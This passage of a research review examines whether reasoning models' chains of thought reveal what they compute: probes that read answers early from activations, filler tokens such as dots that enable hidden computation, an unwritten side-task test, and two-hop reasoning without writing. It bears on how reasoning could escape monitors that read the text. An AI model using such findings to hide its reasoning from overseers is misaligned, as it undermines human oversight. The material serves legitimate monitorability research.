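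To put a number on the pattern, the researchers smooth the accuracy curves, compare their slopes at every twentieth of the reasoning, and average the results:

performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of text reader's accuracy |

They compute the same rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and text reader | Forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|
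| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, R1's 0.417 on MMLU means roughly that the text reader's accuracy rose 42 percentage points more than the probe's. The probe had little left to gain because the activations already contained the answer that the text was still revealing. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond means that the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS's 0.435 on MMLU was similar to R1's result. Unlike R1's, its rate on GPQA-Diamond was far from zero. At 0.227, it was about half its MMLU rate, so even on hard questions GPT-OSS's text revealed the answer later than its activations did.

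The probes are a weaker measure on GPQA-Diamond because Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and applied them unchanged. They predicted 68 percent of R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond and 51 percent of GPT-OSS's. But poor transfer can't fully explain the contrast between the two sets of questions, because forced answering shows the same contrast and needs no training.

A bigger limitation, at least for latent knowledge, is that the rate compares how fast the two accuracies rise, not how high they are. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 40 to 90 percent while the reader's rises from 10 to 60. The rate is zero, even though the reader starts and ends 30 points behind. If a model never wrote down what it had concluded, both accuracy curves could be flat, and the model would get the same score as one that reasons openly.

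The lag also depends on how cautious the text reader is, and this one was prompted to prefer "N/A" to guessing too early. A reader free to answer the questions itself could often have named R1's choice before R1 wrote anything, because both would have answered correctly. So the lag measures how much the text reveals about the model's choice rather than how well an outsider could predict it.

### Model size, backtracking and stopping early

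Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on smaller models that had learned to imitate R1's output. Averaged over the whole text, the best probe predicted 55 percent of final answers for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64 percent at 7 billion, 72 percent at 14 billion and 73 percent at 32 billion, compared with 88 percent for R1 itself. In the first half of the reasoning, the smaller models' text also lagged less far behind the probe. This is probably because a larger model can recall more and so needs to write less to answer the same question. However, the smaller models also differ from R1 in having learned their reasoning by imitation, and at 14 and 32 billion parameters the probes worked at some layers and failed at others for no obvious reason.

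If a model were only acting out its reasoning, we might expect it to write "wait" or "actually" whether or not its answer was in doubt. To test this, the researchers picked out the 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU in which the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. These contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. So these moments are about half as common when the activations point steadily to one answer. This association is too weak to support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief.

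Some individual cases are convincing. Asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, R1 first favored the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, while the probe stayed above 90 percent on one of them throughout.

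The timing of reconsiderations is much less regular. For R1 on MMLU, they were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as in other stretches, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written change of mind sometimes seemed to come before the internal one. The results also changed with the size of the window. A reader can therefore take frequent backtracking as a sign that the model was unsure, but can't use a particular "wait" to tell when its answer changed.

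The researchers also use the probe to cut reasoning short, stopping the model once the probe's confidence passes a threshold and taking the probe's answer. They report saving up to 80 percent of tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. With a threshold of 95 percent, R1 used 68 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its accuracy, and on GPQA-Diamond it used 33 percent fewer with no loss. Goodfire reports that GPT-OSS used 61 percent fewer tokens on MMLU and 26 percent fewer on GPQA-Diamond, keeping 95 and 98 percent of its accuracy respectively. The small losses on MMLU suggest that some of the later reasoning still improved the answers. Goodfire points out that a model rewarded only for accuracy may benefit from continuing to check an answer it is already confident in.

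### Whether the model can tell that it is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tried to predict whether a model's answer is correct, whereas Boppana and colleagues predict the answer itself. They divided the reasoning of six open-weight models into chunks, starting a new chunk wherever the text turned to another approach with a phrase like "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the known solution. The researchers then trained a small probe on the activations at the end of each chunk to predict whether its answer was right.

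Zhang and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it passed 0.9 on the harder AIME competition. The probe's ratings were also well calibrated in most cases, meaning that answers rated 80 percent likely to be right were right about 80 percent of the time. Stopping the 8-billion-parameter model at the first answer the probe rated above 0.85 cut token use on MATH by 24 percent and lowered accuracy only from 88.6 to 88.2 percent.

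The probe worked to some extent even before the model had written the intermediate answer. A tenth of the way through a chunk, its accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79 percent. Accuracy is weak evidence here because about 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well as the probe at its best. The AUC is better evidence because always predicting "correct" would score only 0.5.

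A good AUC may partly reflect the question's difficulty, as with the probes for a hint's influence. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.84 after just four tokens of reasoning, when the model can hardly have checked anything. Within groups of equally difficult questions, that probe's accuracy barely changed as the reasoning went on, which suggests that it was largely detecting difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that activations from before the model starts writing also predict success, but less well at the higher reasoning settings of GPT-OSS, perhaps because the outcome then depends more on what happens during the reasoning. Researchers could separate difficulty from self-assessment by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

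### Early answers in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for answers that models reach before the reasoning ends, using mathematics problems in eleven languages. They showed three models distilled from R1 a fraction r of their own reasoning and made them answer. Forced answering alone can't distinguish a model that has worked out the answer silently from one that has already written it down, so Liu and colleagues also searched the visible text for the correct answer. Their score combines the two:

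latent reasoning score = average over r of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

Here a(r) is the share of problems the model gets right after seeing a fraction r of the reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those problems where the text already contains the answer. If a model gets 70 percent of problems right after a third of its reasoning, and the answer is already written in 10 percent of those cases, that point contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

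For the largest model (32 billion parameters), the score on grade-school problems was 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On AIME problems it was 0.06 in English and zero in Swahili. The gap between grade-school and AIME problems agrees with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The arithmetic is the same in both languages, but the model is less fluent in Swahili and gets less far without writing. How much a model can do without writing therefore depends on the model and the wording as well as the problem.

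Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took English problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved without any reasoning and changed one number in each. Given ten attempts without reasoning, the model still produced the old answer for 32 percent of the edited problems. That figure overstates the memorization somewhat, because about a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing the numbers, the model solved 81 percent of them, which memory of the exact wording could not explain.

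Nemotron-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on the English grade-school problems, although it was more accurate than the other models when stopped early. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept checking it. The extra text wastes tokens, but the reader can already see the answer. Long reasoning after the answer is settled is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model is withholding what it knows.

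In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three models answer after each sentence of their reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised their confidence the most. Gemma 4 typically reached that sentence after 13 to 23 percent of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. The model family made more difference than the set of problems, whereas other researchers have found that difficulty matters most. Data selection may account for some of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues would expect the largest gap on those problems.

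### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A forced answer is weak evidence that the model "already knows" its answer, though these experiments are often summarized that way. It shows what the model would answer if someone stopped it, and on an easy question the instruction to answer may itself trigger the recall. *Drop the Act* (2026) measures how long models keep writing after a correct answer is available. It explicitly separates this from the question of whether the written steps caused the answer, which requires experiments that change the text.

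Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked GPT-OSS 20B's forced choices as it moved through a small text-based maze. The model's preferred move stopped changing a median of 523 tokens before the model committed to it in writing. Before that, it changed six times on average, so many of the early forced choices were temporary. A single forced answer can't show whether it will last. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about probes, since an answer may be readable from the activations when the model's own output would favor something else.

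A probe might also be detecting the next word instead of the final answer. A model that compares several options in its written reasoning has to name them, and its activations must contain each name just before it is written. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the candidate that the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer. They tested both on puzzles, at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. The next-mention probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1 percent of the time, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance.

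This does not overturn the result of Boppana and colleagues. The probes on the puzzles used one token at a time, like the probe that failed on R1. Han and colleagues also tested another model (Qwen3-8B) on MMLU, with a probe that could use all the preceding text. There, the final answer was instead much easier to read than the next option mentioned, and it was readable before any option letter had appeared. Because the model, task and probe all changed together, they could not say which of these mattered. But on MMLU the probe does seem to find more than the next word.

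Even if a model's activations do contain an early answer, that answer might not affect what the model does next. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five smaller models without reasoning training. They trained a probe to predict a yes-or-no answer from the last token before the chain of thought, and it reached an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. This flipped the answers more often than pushing in random directions did, and the models sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

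So the direction affects the answer in those models, although Cox and colleagues kept pushing along it while the model wrote its final answer, which may have altered the last word directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe could predict the answer to some extent, but pushing along its direction rarely changed the answer. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues likewise gained little control over the move by editing highly readable activations. By contrast, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction of the answer changed whether a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was right in up to 55 percent of cases on one logic task. Models probably use their early answers some of the time. We don't know how often R1 does so on MMLU, because Boppana and colleagues did not edit its activations.

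### The label that the hard cases lack

Training a probe requires labeled examples, and the labels determine what the probe can reveal. Boppana and colleagues used the model's own final answers as labels, so nobody needs to know the truth, but the probe can only learn to predict what the model will eventually say. Han and colleagues show this on 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, where their probe predicted the model's answer about 80 percent of the time and the correct one about 12 percent. In the vault example, if the system were going to report that the diamond is safe, this kind of probe would predict "safe" before the report was written.

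A probe for correctness, like that of Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to the goal of ELK, but its labels come from an answer key. Like a reporter, it is useful only if it transfers to questions that people can't check. Their probe transferred well between two sets of school and competition mathematics, but its AUC fell to 0.56 from grade-school mathematics to logic puzzles. Its AUC was still 0.76 from MATH to AIME, but the gap between its confidence and its actual success rate was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME itself. Its confidence was therefore less reliable on problems harder than those it was trained on, which is where people would need to use it.

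Even when the activations contain a correct answer that the model fails to give, finding it may require already knowing the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), researchers copied activations from a chain of thought into a fresh run of the same model. For almost every grade-school problem, including those where the original reasoning had ended in a wrong answer, at least one of these copies produced the right answer. Random vectors of the same size rarely worked in the same places, so the activations did carry useful information. But the researchers tried many copies per problem and recognized the successful one because they already had the solution.

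*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested whether probes transfer to examples where the model is fooled, which is closer to the hard cases. The probes were trained to tell valid reasoning from invalid, using only examples the model had judged correctly. They did well on new examples of that kind but fell to chance or below on examples that had fooled the model. Since the model accepted all the valid reasoning and rejected all the invalid reasoning in the training examples, the probes may have learned to detect acceptance instead of validity, much as a reporter can learn to imitate its evaluator. Alternatively, the model may have had no correct judgment for a probe to find when it was fooled. The probes' accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and only under the first would there be latent knowledge to elicit.

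## Whether writing helps by what it says or by the extra computation

If a model's answer can often be read from its activations early on, it isn't obvious why writing should help. The content of the text might help, as when listing a few dates helps the model recall another. Or the model might benefit from having more positions at which to compute before it must answer, whatever words fill them. In the first case a reader can see part of what produced the answer, but in the second the text could be about something unrelated.

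### Simple questions, with and without writing

Asking questions that need no working out is a good way to test why writing helps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on makes a model write before answering but doesn't change what it learned in training. The models answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions without access to web search. SimpleQA-Verified has realistic questions, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. EntityQuestions fills names into templates, and the study used four templates, which ask for a book's author, a person's spouse, a product's maker or a musician's label.

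For each question the researchers drew 100 answers in each mode. If c of n answers are right, the chance that a random k of them include at least one right answer is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with one right answer in 100 contributes 0.01 to pass@1 and 0.5 to pass@50. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy and pass@100 is the share of questions that the model got right at least once.

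Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. So reasoning produced right answers that had not appeared in 100 attempts without it, besides making models settle more often on answers they already gave some of the time. In 100 attempts, a model can guess some answers by luck, especially years, and a model that reasons first may guess more widely. EntityQuestions limits this problem because the researchers chose templates with many possible answers.

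The benefit of reasoning doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into parts. About 90 percent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. Reasoning helped no more on the questions labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on the others, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

None of this directly shows that the model had stored the fact it failed to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it without reasoning after seeing the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis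 played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By these tests, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success in two but as recalled only after four out of four. The benefit of reasoning is easier to interpret, because it is measured on the same four questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model has full internal knowledge of an answer but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling.

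These facts are latent knowledge, and writing elicits some of them. This case is easier than the one ELK describes, because the researchers know the answers and nothing in the model's training favors a false report. But it shows that written reasoning can do more than record what a model would have said without it.

### Repeated nonsense and lists of facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation alone by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and having the model answer again. Compared with turning reasoning off, this raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. The gain might have come from the model being better trained to answer in reasoning mode, so they also tried the sentence just once in that mode. This did consistently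 worse than the repeated version, so length mattered too. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens but shrank from about 4,000 onwards.

With its real reasoning, the same model averaged 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, after the researchers left out a few questions. For a single attempt, repeating a meaningless sentence seems to have provided most of the benefit. Gekhman and colleagues give more weight to the content of the reasoning because they look at many attempts, where the repeated sentence did worse than real reasoning at every length.

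To test whether the content helps, the researchers started with the model's written reasoning, which was mostly candidate answers, related facts and plans for a search it could not run. They used a language model to extract the facts and remove any that only restated the question or that revealed either the correct answer or the answer the tested model had chosen. They then gave the remaining facts back to the tested model, either in place of its reasoning or as extra context with reasoning off.

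Both versions did considerably better than nonsense of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. The filter had left in facts that mentioned the answer in another connection, and these might have given it away. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the list helped less, but still clearly more than nonsense did.

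When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the rest of the list to the model with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When given nonsense of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming. In this case, a reader can see how the list contributes to the answer.

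### False facts along the way

A model can also recall supporting facts incorrectly. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

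Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. A slope of 1 would be consistent with false facts making no difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the success rates without false facts flattens the fitted line even if false facts make no difference.

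Another of their experiments is a better guide to the size of the effect, because it averages over the same questions each time. They calculated how accurate the model would be if it kept only some of its attempts:

| Attempts kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that recall only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

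Discarding attempts with false facts added just over one percentage point in each case. This suggests that much of the 15-point gap on SimpleQA-Verified and the 39-point gap on EntityQuestions reflects harder questions. These comparisons also do not show that a false fact causes a wrong answer, because the model may recall badly throughout some attempts. A direct test would insert a false fact into otherwise correct reasoning and let the model answer again.

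The result is still of some use to readers, who may be able to check the supporting facts when they cannot check the answer. An error in those facts is a reason to trust the answer less. But a model can get every supporting fact right and still answer wrongly, as it did more than half the time on SimpleQA-Verified.

### Dots in place of reasoning

The repeated "Let me think." is filler, text that is the same for every question and so carries no information about any of them. Filler interests safety researchers because they can't read any reasoning a model does while processing it. Early evidence was reassuring. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) recounts that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered at once.

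Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer could learn to use the extra computation that a row of dots allows. They trained a small model, with 34 million parameters, to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums ignore carrying, so 7 + 3 counts as 0. With twelve items, the model scored 66 percent when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100 percent when the dots came before its answer.

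The model learned to use the dots when half of its training examples had worked solutions in their place that split the puzzle into independent sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones almost never helped either.

The independence of the steps matters because dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they add room for parallel work but hardly any serial steps. A transformer with filler can still solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can solve. Written reasoning can take it beyond that class if the text is long enough. Gekhman and colleagues say that extra tokens help computation by getting around the depth limit of a single forward pass. Their repeated sentence can't have done that, because they fixed its words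 in advance. It can only have let the model do more in parallel, such as searching its memory in several ways at once.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Large models now benefit from filler without the special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) credit Ryan Greenblatt with showing this in 2025. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, they tested the effect in 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including counting, the digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" repeated. The three tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested expressions with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. In the main comparison, the model saw ten solved examples with filler between question and answer, then a new question with the same filler. Where possible, the researchers also supplied the word "Answer:" so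 that the model could not reason in words.

Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 percentage points. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on the nested expressions and from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on the expressions. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on the expressions, while GLM-5 did not clearly improve on either task.

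Their results also include a rise of 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, probably mostly an artifact. The interface did not let the researchers supply the word "Answer:", and with filler the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90 percent of cases. They discarded those responses, which left mainly the problems easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

For Opus 4.5 on multiplication, repeating "pause" after the question added 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question added only 1.6. This difference fits the idea that filler helps by providing extra computation, since the model can't use filler to work on a question that comes later.

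The content of the filler also matters, though, not just the number of extra positions. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut accuracy from 90.6 percent to about zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Some fillers therefore change the kind of response a model gives, apart from any effect on how much it can compute.

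Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model follow an instruction without visibly working on it. They told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5 percent of those cases without filler and 44.5 percent with it, while its multiplication was as accurate as before. The last digits of the two numbers are enough to follow this rule, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are, though Baherwani and colleagues describe the task as computing a property of an answer the model has not yet produced. On two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and 7, filler made no significant difference. The experiment shows that filler can help with a small unwritten side task, but such a task is much simpler than hiding a plan.

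### What happens inside the filler

To find out how filler helps, Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, as it counted variables in code. Animal names helped it a good deal on this task and Fibonacci numbers only a little. The researchers ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but replaced the activations at one layer, across the whole filler, with those from a run with animal names. They measured

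recovery = (accuracy after replacement − accuracy with Fibonacci numbers) ÷ (accuracy with animal names − accuracy with Fibonacci numbers).

Recovery was above 90 percent at layers 0 to 30, fell to 79 percent at layer 40 and 40 percent at layer 60, and was slightly negative from layer 70 on. The researchers conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. The lowest layers are weak evidence for this, because the activations there still mostly reflect which tokens went in. Replacing them is nearly the same as swapping the numbers for animal names, which should recover the gap. The decline in the later layers is more informative, because it suggests that by about layer 70 the rest of the model has already received the information it uses from the filler.

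The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct answer from the activations averaged across the filler. At layer 0 the probes scored 20 percent, the same as guessing, so the activations that the researchers replaced there can't have contained the answer. From layer 15 on, the probes did better with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers. At layer 75 they scored 70.0 percent with animal names, 54.7 percent with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0 percent without filler. The activations therefore contained more readable information about the answer when the filler was more helpful, though the model may not have used it.

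Better accuracy with filler tokens is not enough to show that a model is reasoning over them. On multiplication without solved examples, counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from drawing on anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 percent. A second set of runs showed the same pattern with a larger gain. The model could not have used the filler positions to work on the multiplication, because those positions had no access to the numbers. The researchers suggest that filler may instead change how the model distributes its attention, or that the shift in the answer's position matters.

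Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found much stronger signs of reasoning in other models on other tasks. DeepSeek V3 solved 31 percent of small systems of equations when it answered immediately and 61 percent when it answered after a row of dots. On questions like "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?", filler raised its accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent.

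To see what the dots contributed, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. They copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question into its run on the other. The first question's answer then typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model gave it 6 percent of the time. The dots were identical in both runs, so the model must have stored information specific to each question at those positions and used it.

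The researchers could also decode some of this information. When DeepSeek V3 was asked to add two recalled numbers, the first was readable at the early dots, the second at later ones and, if the model answered correctly, the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was not. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in order through the layers, as they do when the model answers immediately, but in written reasoning each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Computing over dots therefore looks more like one forward pass spread over many positions than like a chain of thought with the words removed.

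The two studies used different models and tasks, so their findings don't contradict each other. Filler can sometimes hold question-specific results and sometimes help in another way. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that researchers designed to have short, definite answers.

### Text, hidden states or computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, sorts results like these under three hypotheses about where reasoning mainly takes place:

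- The text hypothesis is that the content of the written steps carries the reasoning.
- The hidden-state hypothesis is that a sequence of internal states carries it, and the text is only a partial view of them.
- The computation hypothesis is that most of the gain comes from more serial computation, whatever form it takes.

Wang objects that most experiments change three things at once. Asking a model to reason step by step gives it more text, different internal states and more computation, so any of these could explain better answers. Wang proposes comparing six conditions: a baseline, a change to the content of the text, a control text of similar length, a change to the internal states, a sham version of that change, and extra computation alone.

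None of the experiments above has all six, but several isolate one factor:

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, facts or nonsense | Content of the text | Length | Facts help more |
| Gekhman and colleagues, long or short nonsense | Amount of computation | Lack of content | Longer text helps more, up to a point |
| Brauer and colleagues, copying between runs | Activations at the filler | Filler text and its length | The answer shifts towards the other question's |
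| Baherwani and colleagues, hiding the question | What the filler can draw on | Filler text and its length | The gain survives |

The comparison of facts with nonsense supports the text hypothesis, and comes close to the kind of test that Wang finds missing from most work supporting that hypothesis. The effect of longer nonsense supports a role for computation, though not for serial computation. The result of copying activations between runs supports the hidden-state hypothesis, because the visible filler text was the same. A gain that remains when the filler has no access to the question doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses well.

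Wang concludes that the hidden-state hypothesis should be the default, while allowing exceptions. One argument for it is that researchers can improve reasoning by changing activations, without asking for a chain of thought. Wang cites a paper by He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), now titled *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They boosted a feature in Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it generated its first token. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the boosted model also wrote more, averaging 83 tokens instead of 17. Qwen3-0.6B went from 14 tokens to 357, nearly as many as when asked to reason. The boost seems to have made the models write out their reasoning, so the improvement may come from the extra text.

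Wang also treats Pfau and colleagues' dots as evidence for the computation hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about serial computation, which dots barely increase. The extra computation that dots do allow takes place in hidden states, as Brauer and colleagues' copying experiment shows directly. Added positions and hidden states are therefore not really rival explanations of the same gain, since a model can use the added positions only through its hidden states.

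Wang's own experiments, on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, compare the best method of each type using similar amounts of computation. Methods that change hidden states did best on grade-school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points. Text-based methods did best on questions that required an explicit plan for looking things up, by 2.3 points. Extra sampling and search did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points, and no type was clearly best on programming. Methods that change hidden states therefore came first on one of four benchmarks, and they also came first in one of four conditions that Wang constructed. Wang calls these two cases "ordinary", and the argument for treating hidden states as the default depends heavily on that label.

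The best evidence for Wang's view is a more direct comparison on the grade-school problems. Removing the relevant hidden states while preserving the text did 4.9 points more damage than corrupting the text while preserving those states. On the questions that required a plan, corrupting the text did more damage, by 1.9 points.

This supports a narrower conclusion than the one in Wang's title. Written steps affect an answer only through the activations they produce, so it is unsurprising that hidden states matter. To learn what a model knows, we need to find out whether those states contain information that the text leaves out. With dots they clearly can, but in the king of Nepal example, much of the information the model used was in the text. Wang expects the text to become important again for tasks that require explicit intermediate steps. Which tasks require them depends on how much the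 model can do without writing.

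## How much models can work out without writing

The simplest test of unwritten reasoning is a question that depends on an unstated intermediate fact, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning can name John Lennon first and then recall that he was married to Yoko Ono. A model that has to answer immediately must identify Lennon in its activations and then look up his spouse before the forward pass ends. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. If models could not answer two-hop questions without writing, they presumably could not plan anything complicated without writing either, and a reader could expect such a plan to appear in the chain of thought.

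### Which facts a model can join

For years the evidence was hard to interpret. Models sometimes answered two-hop questions correctly but often failed, even when they could answer both halves separately. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a success proves little if the model may have read the complete answer in pretraining, which is very hard to rule out by filtering the corpus. Some researchers had produced silent two-hop reasoning in toy models, but trained them quite differently from large language models. Others had run a well-controlled experiment but tested only one type of fact, such as which city a person is linked to.

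Balesni and colleagues therefore taught four models made-up facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers generated 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both the separate facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings, which helps a model learn the fact instead of memorizing one sentence.

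All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing. Without writing, they did no better than chance. The two open-weight models gave the correct city about the same probability as an answer picked at random from another test question.

The order in which a model stores its facts could contribute to this failure but does not seem to fully explain it. A forward pass goes through the layers in one direction, so if the model looks up Russ's spouse at layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace at layer 10, it identifies the spouse too late to use the second fact. But if facts were spread randomly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in a workable order, and accuracy would be around 50 percent instead of chance. Llama still failed when the researchers forced the right order by training the first facts into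 layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. They then added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its answers did not improve.

From these results alone, one might conclude that models can't join facts silently. Changing how the model acquired the facts gave a different picture:

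| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop answers without writing |
|---|---|
| Both from fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among ten unrelated chains | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% correct |

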